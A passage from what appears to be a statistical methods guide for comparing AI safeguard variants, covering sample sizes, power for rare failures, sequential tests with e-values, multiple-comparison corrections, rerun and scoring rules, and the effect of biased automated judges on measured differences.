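Suppose the developer can afford 200 conversations per variant, and both variants face the same scenarios. With *m* scenarios and *k* conversations per variant in each, the variance of the average difference is (τ² + *w*/*k*)/*m*, where τ² is the variance of the true differences between scenarios and *w* the rerun variance of both variants together. For τ² = 0.05 and *w* = 0.20, three ways of spending the budget compare as follows:

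| Scenarios × repeats | Standard error | Half-width of 95% interval | Power for a difference of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 1 | 3.5 points | 7.0 points | 80% |
| 40 × 5 | 4.7 points | 9.6 points | 54% |
| 10 × 20 | 7.7 points | 17.5 points | 21% |

The half-widths and power come from the *t* distribution, so the ten-scenario design is slightly worse than its standard error alone would imply. Forty scenarios would need unlimited repeats to match the precision of 200, because √(0.05/40) is also 3.5 points. If a new scenario costs no more than a rerun, the developer should therefore run as many different scenarios as possible, once each.

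Real evaluations can lose even more precision than this. When Qiu drew 100 mathematics problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points. Drawing the 100 problems from fewer templates raised it to 3.9 points with 50 templates, 6.6 with 20 and 9.2 with 10. Variants of one template added little information because their intraclass correlation was about 0.74. On the coding benchmark, where the tasks come from 12 software projects, the correlation within a project was only about 0.03. Even so, taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of choosing them at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

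Qiu's figures are for the score of one system, so a comparison on shared scenarios may lose less.

### When a new scenario costs more than a rerun

Let one more conversation with each variant cost 1 unit and a new scenario *c* units, not counting its conversations. A design with *m* scenarios and *k* repeats then costs *m*(*c* + *k*). For a budget of *B* units, *m* is *B*/(*c* + *k*), and the variance becomes

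(τ² + *w*/*k*)(*c* + *k*)/*B* = (τ²*c* + *w* + τ²*k* + *wc*/*k*)/*B*.

Only τ²*k* and *wc*/*k* depend on the number of repeats. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

*k* = √(*c* × *w*/τ²).

With the values above, *w*/τ² is 4. If a scenario costs nine times as much as a rerun, the best number of repeats is √36 = 6. For a budget of 600 units, the possible designs include these:

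| Repeats per scenario | Scenarios | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 6.5 points |
| 3 | 50 | 4.8 points |
| 6 | 40 | 4.6 points |
| 12 | 28 | 4.9 points |
| 20 | 20 | 5.5 points |

Rough guesses of *c* and τ² are good enough, because halving or doubling the best number of conversations per scenario raises the standard error by only about 6%. If a language model writes the scenarios almost for free, the formula gives a number below 1, and each scenario should run once.

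### When repeats are still worth having

Repeats matter most for a fixed scenario set, because the variance *w*/(*km*) then depends only on the total number of conversations. In the example with 200 conversations per variant, the standard error would be 3.2 points for all three designs. If the developer instead draws *m* scenarios at random from a finite library of *M* and wants to know about the whole library, the variance between scenarios is multiplied by 1 − *m*/*M*. Qiu found that leaving out such corrections made his predictions wrong by 13% to 35%.

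Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, give another reason to repeat some tasks in a fixed set. They consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, but a budget for only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. If the model always succeeds or always fails on each task, one run per task gives the exact score, but the evaluator can't know that the other runs would agree, so the interval has to stay wide. They therefore run every task once and repeat 220 chosen at random. If the repeats rarely disagree with the first runs, the interval can be narrower. In a replay of recorded results, it was narrower on average than with uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%. The method estimates the average over the planned runs, which is more limited than the failure rate a developer wants to know, but the argument for running a sample of scenarios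 twice applies to both.

An evaluator can also decide during the test which prompts to repeat. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes an adaptive rule for doing this with a fixed set of prompts. In a simulation, the rule identified the better of two systems in 84% of runs, compared with 73% for running the prompts in rotation.

Even with sampled scenarios, running each one a few times helps if replies vary a lot and nobody can write more scenarios. In an example by Miller, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Asking every question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and asking it four times reduces it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. In another of his examples, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recounts, more responses per question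 lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%, as much as tripling the number of questions would.

Repeats also let you estimate *w* and τ² for the next test, so running every scenario twice is a reasonable compromise if the budget allows.

Some uncertainty remains no matter how the developer divides the conversations. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* measures how reliably benchmarks rank the models behind AI agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even infinitely many tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097, because too few versions of the software around the models had been tested. Safeguard comparisons are often limited in a similar way by relying on a single user simulator, and adding a second one may then be a better use of money than adding another hundred scenarios.

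### Power by simulation

The formulas are less reliable when there are few scenarios, unequal numbers of conversations or related scenarios. The developer can then simulate the whole experiment on a computer, without calling a language model:

1. Draw a failure rate for A and one for B in each scenario. An easy way is to draw a difficulty that both variants share and a separate benefit for B, both on the log-odds scale, and to adjust their averages and spreads until the failure rates and τ² match the plan.
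2. Draw the number of failures in *k* conversations from the binomial distribution for each variant and scenario. If scenarios share a persona or theme, give each family a difficulty and a benefit of its own as well.
3. Analyse the simulated data exactly as planned, including any rule for unfinished conversations.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The power is the share of runs with a significant result in favour of B.
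5. Swap the failure rates of A and B at random in each scenario, so that neither is better on average, and run the simulation again. About 5% of the results should be significant. If the share is much higher, the planned analysis gives too many false alarms.

With 10,000 runs, an estimated power of 80% is usually within 1 percentage point of the true value. With 1,000 runs, it can easily be off by 2 points.

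*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), a study of teams of AI agents, uses this kind of method. It keeps the design fixed, adds an effect of known size and rebuilds the outcomes from resampled residuals, which have one part shared by the whole cluster and another that varies within it. The smallest detectable effect is the one that the test detects in 80% of simulations. When no effect was added, the test gave a significant result in 4% to 7% of simulations, close to the intended 5%.

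A simulation's results depend on its assumptions about the scenarios, so the developer should also simulate an unfavourable case. For example, B's whole benefit might come from one type of scenario that makes up a fifth of the population. A test with eight scenarios would then have a 17% chance of including none of that type. With 40 scenarios, that chance is almost zero.

### Rare failures

Small tests are of little use for comparing two safeguards that both rarely fail. In a two-sided test with 80% power, distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes about 4,670 independent prompts per safeguard, compared with 82 for distinguishing 40% from 20%. The rate halves in both cases, but when failures are rare, the number of prompts needed to detect a halving is roughly 47 divided by the higher rate, so a rate ten times lower requires ten times as many prompts.

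Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this reasoning to eight evaluation suites. She assumed that a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and simulated the power to detect a reduction to 0.5%. None of the suites reached 80%. Four of her results are easy to check with the normal approximation:

| Suite | Prompts | Kaur's simulation | Formula, one-sided test | Formula, two-sided test |
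|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 16% | 10% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 20% | 13% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 24% | 15% |
| SafetyBench, Chinese subset | 2,100 | 59.3% | 59% | 47% |

Her figures are correct for the one-sided test she used. With the more common two-sided test, the suites do even worse. The formula also gives her required sample sizes of 3,679 prompts per group for a one-sided test and 4,670 for a two-sided one.

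The audit calculates only what a suite is large enough to detect at assumed failure rates. Kaur notes that XSTest measures needless refusals and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so neither would normally be used to measure a 1% rate of harmful answers. At an assumed failure rate of 8%, half of the suites have enough prompts to detect a drop to 4%. Kaur also distinguishes comparing two models from putting an upper bound on one model's failure rate, which takes far fewer prompts.

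Kaur's calculation treats the two models' results as independent, although developers usually give both models the same prompts. Sharing prompts can greatly reduce the number needed if the new safeguard only prevents failures and never causes any. McNemar's exact test requires six discordant prompts, meaning prompts on which only one model fails, and the expected number must be about eight to give an 80% chance of getting six. If B prevents half of A's failures, 0.5% of prompts are discordant, so about 1,600 shared prompts would be enough. This is the best case, and an output filter may come close to it. With two system prompts and replies that vary at random, the models' rare failures will seldom fall on the same prompts, and the number needed stays closer to 4,670. Related prompts raise it further.

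*EvoSafeHarness* (2026) shows the same limit in real results. It tested a defence for AI agents in 15 combinations of model and field of use, with 70 attacks in each. The same attacks ran with and without the defence, and the reduction in successful attacks was significant in 13 combinations. In the other two, only one or two of the 70 attacks (1.4% to 2.9%) had succeeded without the defence, so even a perfect defence could not have produced a p-value below 0.5.

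A developer with a small budget can use harder scenarios, in which both variants fail more often. Kaur makes a similar argument for skilled attackers, whose attempts distinguish safe from unsafe models better than a fixed list of prompts does. A stricter definition of failure also raises the failure rates. Both methods change what the comparison measures, because a safeguard that does better under heavy pressure may not do better against the rare failures that occur in ordinary use.

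### A sample size from Cohen's *h*

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety layer that detects signs of self-harm or violence in a conversation and tells the chatbot how to respond. Five psychologists rated simulated conversations with two language models, with and without the layer. The main outcome was whether the chatbot escalated properly, for example by pointing the user to a crisis line.

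The researchers planned for McNemar's test and calculated that they needed at least 197 conversations containing a risk for each language model. They had no pilot data and chose a smallest meaningful effect of 0.20 on the scale of Cohen's *h*, which is the difference between two rates after an arcsine transformation:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂.

An *h* of 0.20 corresponds to the difference between 60% and 50%, or between about 10% and 5%. The number 197 follows from (1.96 + 0.84)²/0.20² = 196.2. This formula contains no share of discordant pairs, and McNemar's test cannot be planned without one. For rates of 50% and 60%, the formula for shared scenarios gives:

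| Discordant pairs | Pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 10% | 77 |
| 25% | 194 |
| 40% | 312 |
| 50% | 391 |

Areias and colleagues therefore implicitly assume that about a quarter of the pairs are discordant, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the paired outcomes. If the outcomes were unrelated, half of the pairs would be discordant and the study would need twice as many pairs. The researchers call 197 an upper bound because their final analysis used four categories instead of two, but it is not an upper bound if the correlation is lower than 0.5. A high correlation is plausible because the two conversations in each pair were identical until the first confirmed escalation.

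McNemar's test counts pairs of conversations, and each pair needs one conversation without the layer. Two language models with 197 pairs each would therefore have needed 394 conversations without the layer. The study had 262, because 400 of its 662 conversations had the layer switched on. Its 499 conversations with a risk, about 250 per language model if evenly divided, would seem to be enough only if 197 meant single conversations.

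The main result holds despite the smaller sample because the effects were much larger than the study was planned to detect. The estimated probability of proper escalation rose by 25.6 percentage points for GPT-5-chat (95% interval 7.2 to 50.0) and by 59.2 points for Qwen3.5-27B (39.3 to 73.5). The smaller sample matters more for the claim that the layer preserved the chatbot's rapport with the user. For GPT-5-chat, the odds of a higher rapport rating changed by a factor of 0.72 (interval 0.44 to 1.21). The change was not significant, but the interval includes a reduction of more than half.

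### Showing that a cheaper safeguard is no worse

The non-inferiority margin is the largest deterioration a developer would accept. A cheaper safeguard B passes when the upper limit of the 95% interval for *p*_B − *p*_A is below this margin.

For shared scenarios and a margin *M*, the required number is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ψ − δ²)/(*M* − δ)²,

where δ is now the true amount by which B's failure rate exceeds A's. If both variants fail in 12.5% of conversations and 15% of scenarios are discordant, a margin of 10 points takes 118 scenarios. A margin of 5 points takes 471. If B is actually 3 points worse, which the developer would still accept under the 10-point margin, the number rises from 118 to 239. Planning for exactly equal safeguards is therefore risky when the cheaper one is probably slightly worse.

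The developer has to choose the margin before the test, because a wide enough margin lets almost any safeguard pass. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) includes an equivalence test, which requires the difference to lie within the margin in both directions. A first sample of 20 was too small to support a claim of no effect. With a sample of 49, 16 of 20 models counted as equivalent at a margin of ±0.15, and 19 at a margin of ±0.20.

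The margin should also be well below the benefit of the existing safeguard. If the failure rate is 30% with no safeguard and 12.5% with A, a margin of 17.5 points would allow the developer to replace A with something that does nothing. If B passes with a margin of 5 points, the developer can conclude with the usual confidence that B keeps at least 12.5 points of A's 17.5-point reduction, provided A works as well in the new test as it did before.

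## Stopping early, adding conversations and testing several variants

The sample sizes above assume a single analysis at the end. But simulated conversations usually finish in batches, and a developer who sees B clearly ahead after 20 scenarios will be tempted to stop there.

### Repeated looks

If A and B have the same failure rate, a single test at the 5% level wrongly finds a difference in 5% of experiments. If a developer tests after each of five equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the false-positive rate rises to about 14%. It would be 23% if the five tests were independent, but each test includes all the earlier data, so the errors partly coincide. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* tabulates these rates for normally distributed outcomes, giving 8% for two tests, 14% for five and 19% for ten. The rate approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.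 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe had already investigated such rates in 1969, with exact results for binomial data.

Adding conversations after a result narrowly misses significance has the same effect. A developer who gets a p-value of 0.08 from 40 scenarios, runs 40 more and tests all 80 is using a two-look procedure, which has a false-positive rate of up to 8%.

With small counts, exact tests start from a lower false-positive rate, which can hide the increase caused by repeated testing. Suppose a developer runs McNemar's exact test after every discordant scenario, up to a maximum of ten. If the variants are equal, the test has a 3.1% chance of first becoming significant at six to nothing and a 2.3% chance of first doing so at eight to one. The total is 5.5%, which is close to the usual 5% but more than twice the 2.1% rate of a single test after ten discordant scenarios. According to *Interim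 analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, the rate rises to 17% with up to 50 pairs and 23% with up to 100.

### A plan with two looks

The simplest remedy is to choose the number of scenarios in advance and ignore the results until all have run. A group-sequential plan allows a few checks of the results at preset points, using stricter thresholds to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

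The O'Brien–Fleming boundaries require very strong evidence to stop early and leave the final test almost unchanged. With two equally spaced looks, the developer stops halfway if the p-value is below 0.0052 and otherwise tests at 0.048 at the end. The two thresholds add up to 5.3%, but the overall false positive rate is 5% because some false positives would occur at both looks. Pocock's boundaries use the same threshold at each look, which is 0.029 for two looks. They make an early stop more likely but can require about 11% more scenarios.

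For the failure rates in the first invented data set, which require about 60 shared scenarios with McNemar's exact test, a two-look O'Brien–Fleming plan could run as follows:

1. After 30 scenarios, A alone has failed in seven and B alone in none. The p-value is 0.016, so the developer continues.
2. After 60 scenarios, the count is 11 to 2. The p-value is 0.022, which is below 0.048, so the developer concludes that B is better.

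Stopping at the first look would have required a split of at least nine to nothing. With the expected failure rates, the chance of that is only about 7%, so the plan saves two scenarios on average. It would save many more if the difference between the safeguards were larger. If A failed in 40% of scenarios and B in none, the developer would stop halfway 91% of the time.

The extra look increases the required sample size only slightly. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, a plan for a medical trial, has three looks with thresholds of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37%, which raise the number of patients required from 546 to 560. In simulations of yes-or-no outcomes, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that one interim look raised the maximum from 500 per group to at most 519. A developer who can't predict when batches will finish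 can use a spending function, which sets in advance how much of the 5% is available at each stage of the test. The timing of the looks can then change, as *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* explains.

Stopping because B looks hopeless does not increase false positives, but without a planned boundary it can greatly reduce power.

### Tests that allow stopping at any time

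An anytime-valid test keeps its false-positive rate at or below 5% no matter how often the developer checks the results or why they stop. Many such tests use e-values. An e-value is calculated from the data, is never negative, and averages at most 1 over repeated experiments if the null hypothesis is true. A large e-value is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis.

For shared scenarios, a simple e-value is a likelihood ratio. If the variants are equally good, A is expected to fail in half of the discordant scenarios. Before the test, the developer chooses an alternative, for example that A fails in 80% of them. Each scenario in which only A fails then multiplies the e-value by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each in which only B fails multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. These factors average 1, as the definition requires. Concordant scenarios leave the e-value unchanged.

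The nine discordant scenarios in the first invented data set might have occurred in this order:

| Discordant scenario | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only this variant fails | A | A | B | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| E-value so far | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 10.7 | 17.2 |

If A is no worse than B, the probability that the e-value ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20 (Ville's inequality). The developer can therefore check the e-value after every scenario and stop once it reaches 20. Here it ends at 17.2, and one more scenario in which only A fails would raise it to 27.5.

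The inverse of an e-value is a valid p-value. Here it is 0.058, compared with 0.0195 from the one-sided exact test. The evidence is weaker because the e-value method allows the developer to stop at any time. The choice of 80% affects only the power, as long as the developer chooses it in advance.

This test is one-sided. For a two-sided test at 5%, the developer averages the e-value with its mirror image, which assumes that B fails more often. When A is clearly worse, the mirror image is close to zero, so the original e-value has to reach about 40. That requires a split of eight to nothing, whereas the fixed-sample test needs six to nothing.

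For the invented failure rates, the three approaches compare as follows. The figures are approximate, and each plan has about 80% power.

| Plan, two-sided 5% level | Maximum number of scenarios | Average if B is better as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample, exact test | 60 | 60 |
| Two looks, O'Brien–Fleming | 60 | 58 |
| E-value after every scenario | 70 | 49 |

If there is no difference, the e-value plan nearly always uses all 70 scenarios, ten more than the fixed sample.

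When each variant has its own scenarios, the developer can use the method in *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (Turner, Ly and Grünwald, 2021), which groups the conversations into blocks, for example of one conversation with A and one with B. A block's e-value is the probability of its results under the two expected failure rates, divided by their probability if both variants had the average of those rates. With expected rates of 30% and 12.5%, a block in which only A fails multiplies the running e-value by 1.57, and one in which only B fails multiplies it by 0.52. For the invented totals, the product is 6.5, far below 20, even though the expected rates match the observed ones exactly. In practice, the method re-estimates the rates from earlier blocks. The developer may stop only between blocks. In the paper's simulations, the average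 sample size was close to the fixed sample that Fisher's test requires for the same power, but the maximum was larger.

E-values also remain valid when the developer adds conversations. If the first 40 scenarios are inconclusive, the developer can run more and multiply the old e-value by the new one, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls optional continuation. A standard confidence interval is not valid after this, but *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (2022) provides valid intervals for the difference, the ratio and the odds ratio.

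Bayesian methods do not automatically offer the same protection. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that a posterior distribution is valid whatever the stopping rule, because it depends only on the prior and the data. That is correct for someone who accepts the prior, but a valid posterior does not limit the false-positive rate. With a flat prior, a 97.5% probability that B is better corresponds roughly to a two-sided p-value of 0.05, so five looks with a 97.5% cutoff in either direction would again give a false-positive rate of about 14%. *Knowing When to Stop* also requires test items to be run in random order, which is good advice for every sequential method, because if the easy scenarios come first, an early result describes only those.

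### Savings in comparisons of robots

Robotics researchers also compare success rates after 10 to 60 trials, and have developed sequential tests for doing so. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one called STEP. The user chooses a maximum number of trials, and STEP divides the permitted false-positive rate evenly among them. It calculates in advance which success counts would justify stopping after each trial. In the paper's simulations, STEP kept the false-positive rate within the permitted limit, but repeating Barnard's test after every trial did not.

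STEP stopped early when the difference was large. One robot control program succeeded in 92% of 50 trials at folding a towel and another in 56%, and STEP needed only 19 to 23 trials of each. With observed rates of 59% and 68%, it reached no decision after 100 trials of each, and the researchers estimate that a maximum of 500 would have been necessary. On a task with success rates of 0% and 3%, the case most relevant to rare safeguard failures, STEP needed 225 trials per program at the 1% level, while two other sequential methods needed 329 and 417. The reported saving of up to 32% is also relative to other sequential methods, not to a fixed sample.

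*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) compares sequential tests with fixed samples. For success-or-failure outcomes, the sequential tests needed 25% to 35% fewer trials in simulation and 16% to 25% fewer on real robots. The fixed samples, 200 and 50 trials per program, were somewhat arbitrary, so the saving might have been smaller against a well-planned fixed sample. On real robots, only two of the five comparisons ended early. The larger saving of about 70% applies to simulated tasks scored with partial credit. Ratings of harm might give a similar saving in safeguard tests, but the tests would then compare average ratings instead of failure rates.

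*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of efficient evaluation methods, also concludes that comparing models of similar quality may require almost the full benchmark. A fixed sample is therefore better for most small comparisons of safeguards, especially if the scenarios already exist and are cheap to run. Sequential testing is more useful when experts have to review every conversation, or when the new safeguard may be much better.

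### Counting scenarios in a sequential test

Running several conversations per scenario can invalidate a sequential test. Suppose A always fails and B never does in half of all scenarios, and the reverse is true in the other half, so the variants are equally good on average. If the developer runs each scenario five times with each variant and multiplies the e-value once per pair of conversations, the e-value after the first scenario is either 1.6⁵ = 10.5 or 0.4⁵ = 0.01. Its average is 5.2 instead of 1, so the guarantee no longer holds.

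The remedy is to update the e-value once per scenario, after all its conversations have finished. *Beyond Binary Success* uses a formula that works for this. The e-value is multiplied by

1 + ξ*d*,

where *d* is A's failure rate in the scenario minus B's, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen before the scenario runs. If A is no worse than B on average, the expected factor is at most 1. With one conversation per variant and ξ = 0.6, the formula gives the same factors of 1.6 and 0.4 as before.

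In the second invented data set, with eight scenarios and five conversations per variant in each scenario, the result is 1.6 × 1.48 × 1.12 × 1.12 = 3.0. Treating the 40 pairs of conversations as independent would give a result between 46 and 176, depending on how the developer matched the runs. The same error makes group-sequential tests too optimistic.

In the robot towel test, the 50 trials of each program came from five starting positions, each repeated ten times. STEP assumes independent trials, so the result is evidence about those five positions and much weaker evidence about new ones.

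### Choosing the best of several variants

Developers often write several system prompts, test them all on the same scenarios and keep the one with the fewest failures. Its observed failure rate is usually lower than its true rate, because the best performer tends to be lucky as well as good. If five prompts all have a true failure rate of 20% and each runs once on the same 40 scenarios, the best will show a rate of about 14% on average, assuming a correlation of 0.4 between the outcomes of different prompts. If each prompt had its own 40 scenarios, the average would be about 13%, so sharing scenarios reduces this bias only slightly.

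Testing several variants also creates more chances for a false positive. The correction of Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, limits the probability of any false positive to 5%. The developer sorts the *n* p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.05/*n*, 0.05/(*n* − 1) and so on up to 0.05, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Here it is applied to three new prompts, each compared with the current prompt A on the same 40 scenarios:

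| Invented data | Only A fails | Only the new prompt fails | Exact p-value | Holm's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 9 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.017 |
| D | 9 | 1 | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 0.039 | 0.050 |

All three improvements are significant. If D's count had also been 8 to 1, its p-value of 0.039 would have exceeded 0.025, and neither D nor B would have passed. The older Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.017, so only C would pass.

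Holm's procedure limits the probability of wrongly concluding that any of the new prompts differs from A to at most 5%. If *m* of the new prompts are in fact no different from A, the procedure compares the first of them it reaches with a threshold of at most 0.05/*m*. The probability that any of their *m* p-values is that small is at most 5%. This holds even if the tests are related, as they are here because all three use the same conversations with A.

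Holm points out that his method does not give narrower confidence intervals than Bonferroni's. For three comparisons, each interval needs a 98.3% confidence level. The Bonett–Price interval for B's advantage then runs from −1 to 35 points and includes zero, although B passes Holm's test.

Claiming that B is better than A in every one of several categories of harm requires a significant test result in each category, but no correction for multiple tests. If the claim is false, B is no better than A in at least one category, and the test in that category will wrongly find an improvement at most 5% of the time. In the 2025 robot study, Snyder and colleagues tested three tasks at the 1% level and reported a combined level of 3%, but 1% would have been correct.

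Holm's method does not correct the exaggerated estimate. The best solution is to choose a winner on one set of scenarios and compare it with A once on a fresh set. An ordinary test at 5% is then enough, and the estimated difference is unbiased if the developer leaves out the selection data. Fresh scenarios matter even more if the developer rewrote the prompts after reading the failures, because the new wording may fix only those cases.

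### Reruns, dropped conversations and scoring rules

Decisions about individual conversations can change the result as much as checking it repeatedly. In the first invented data set, the p-value is 0.039. Excluding one scenario, perhaps because the simulated user behaved oddly, raises it to 0.070 if only A failed in that scenario, and lowers it to 0.008 if it is the one scenario where only B failed.

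Reruns are especially risky when they depend on the outcome. A developer who suspects that a glitch caused each of B's failures might rerun every failed conversation once and keep the second result. If B fails in 20% of conversations and all scenarios are equally hard, these reruns lower its apparent failure rate to 4%. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the apparent rate is 12%, which is still far too low.

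Developers have similar freedom in choosing scoring rules. A developer may decide after reading the transcripts that a partial refusal should count as a success, which may help one variant more than the other. Trying three definitions of failure and reporting the most favourable result is the same as running three tests and reporting the smallest p-value.

A short plan written before the first conversation prevents most of these problems. It should specify:

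- the number of scenarios, the timing of any looks and the threshold at each;
- the variants, the main comparison and any correction for several tests;
- which technical errors justify a rerun, such as a lost connection, and how many attempts are allowed;
- how to count conversations that never finish;
- the exact definition of a failure.

The rerun rule should depend only on error messages and apply equally to both variants. If the chatbot or the safeguard causes a conversation to break off, counting it under a stated rule is better than excluding it. The developer should report how many conversations are missing for each variant and check whether the conclusion holds if all of B's missing conversations count as failures and all of A's as successes.

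If a scoring rule turns out to be unworkable, the developer can revise it, rescore every conversation without knowing which variant produced it, and report the results under both rules. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the reporting guideline for randomized medical trials, likewise recommends that researchers explain any interim analyses and stopping rules.

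## When the automated judge makes mistakes

The calculations so far treat the judge's labels as correct, but a judge can miss a real failure or flag a conversation in which the safeguard held. A real failure is one that careful human raters would find under the written definition. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of failure-free conversations that it does not flag.

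If a variant truly fails at rate *p*, the judge reports on average

*r* = *p* × Se + (1 − *p*) × (1 − Sp),

where Se is the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The first term counts the real failures that the judge flags, and the second counts its false alarms. Rearranging gives

*r* = (1 − Sp) + *p* × (Se + Sp − 1).

If both numbers are the same for A and B, the term 1 − Sp cancels in the comparison:

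*r*_A − *r*_B = (*p*_A − *p*_B) × (Se + Sp − 1).

The factor Se + Sp − 1 is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, J is 0.8, and true failure rates of 30% and 12.5% appear as 34% and 20%. B still looks better, but the difference shrinks from 17.5 points to 14. With separate scenarios, reaching 80% power takes 157 scenarios per variant instead of 85.

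Each safeguard's measured failure rate can be much further off. If a safeguard fails in 1% of conversations, the same judge flags 10.8% as failures, and 11 of every 12 flags are false alarms.

### Errors that differ between the variants

Suppose A and B both truly fail in 10% of conversations, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both. Its specificity is 0.95 for A but only 0.85 for B, because B words its replies differently. Perhaps B names the danger before it declines, and the judge mistakes some of these refusals for harmful advice. The judge then reports 9% + 4.5% = 13.5% for A and 9% + 13.5% = 22.5% for B. More conversations make this false result look more certain:

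| Separate conversations per variant | Typical 95% interval for B minus A | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | −8 to 26 points | 18% |
| 200 | 2 to 16 points | 66% |
| 1,000 | 6 to 12 points | almost 100% |

As with a single simulated user, no number of conversations averages this error out.

A reviewer without human labels can still calculate how much the judge's error rates would have to differ between the variants to explain a result. In the first invented data set, the judge's reported failure rates are 30% for A and 12.5% for B. If both variants truly failed in 12.5% of conversations and the judge made no mistakes with B, it would have to wrongly flag 20% of A's good conversations. That is a large difference in error rates, but real judges have shown larger ones.

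Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used two judges to compare two language models on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw labels put it 12.7 points behind with one judge and 11.5 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Both judges were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (Youden's J of 0.09 and 0.18) than for Qwen (0.38 and 0.53). These judges were unusually weak, and the task was exam questions, but a judge whose accuracy differs between two safeguards can distort their comparison in the same way.

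*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) comes closer to a comparison of two safeguards. Afrasyab gave four language models medical questions, many with important information missing. The standard prompt was a request for an accurate and safe answer. The new prompt was an instruction to list the missing evidence and avoid a definitive diagnosis when the evidence was insufficient. Across 1,200 pairs of responses, the main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, rated 49.3% of responses as unsafely overconfident with the standard prompt and 24.7% with the new one. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, scored the same responses, and its scores showed a reduction of only 13.1 percentage points. When the judges disagreed, the main judge was almost always the one that rated the response unsafe (1,147 times against 15).

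Physicians reviewed several samples without knowing the prompt or the judges' labels. In one sample, the main judge flagged all six responses that most physicians considered unsafe, but its specificity was only 0.55. If those figures held for both prompts, the true unsafe rate would be about 8% with the standard prompt and −37% with the new one. A negative rate is impossible, so the judge must have raised false alarms less often with the new prompt than in that sample, which may explain part of the measured gain. In another sample, balanced across models and prompts, the physicians found only 6.7% of responses unsafe, which is hard to reconcile with a true reduction of 24.7 points.

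The direction of the effect is more credible. Afrasyab also tested prompts with the same section headings but different instructions, and the main judge's unsafe rate ranged from 23% to 80%, so the headings alone did not determine its ratings. However, the evidence from the physicians is limited, and the author's company funded the study.

### Why high agreement is not enough

Developers often check a judge against a few human labels, report the agreement, and then analyse the judge's labels as if they were human ones. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the example with two equally good safeguards, the judge's false alarms fall mostly on B. The judge still agrees with humans in 90% of conversations, and kappa is 0.59, just below the range conventionally called "substantial", but neither number shows this imbalance.

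Arawjo, whose interval simulations assumed correct scores, also simulated biased judges. For yes-or-no labels, higher agreement with humans, measured by kappa, reduced the risk of a false positive but did not remove it. In one setting with a kappa of 0.81, tests on the raw labels found a nonexistent difference about 37% of the time. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was greatest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, and it returned to 5% only above 0.99. A judge with little random error agrees well with humans, but the low noise also makes a small constant bias more likely to produce a statistically significant difference.

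The same thing happened with real essays. Arawjo took 860 essays on four topics, which trained human raters had scored without a significant difference between topics (*p* = 0.47). Six language models also scored the essays, and their average agreed with a sample of the human ratings at a kappa of 0.66. But a test on the models' scores found a significant difference between topics (*p* = 0.0002), mainly because the models overrated essays on one topic. Correcting the test with 30 human-rated essays per topic raised the p-value to 0.31. Over 300 random choices of those essays, the corrected test found a significant difference 5% of the time.

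### The wording of the judge's instructions

A judge's error rates also depend on how its instructions describe a failure. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* using records of AI agents at work. They gave four inexpensive judge models the same records with several versions of a safety policy that three annotators had certified as equivalent in meaning. They also ran each judge three times with identical policy wording to measure how often its verdict changed by chance.

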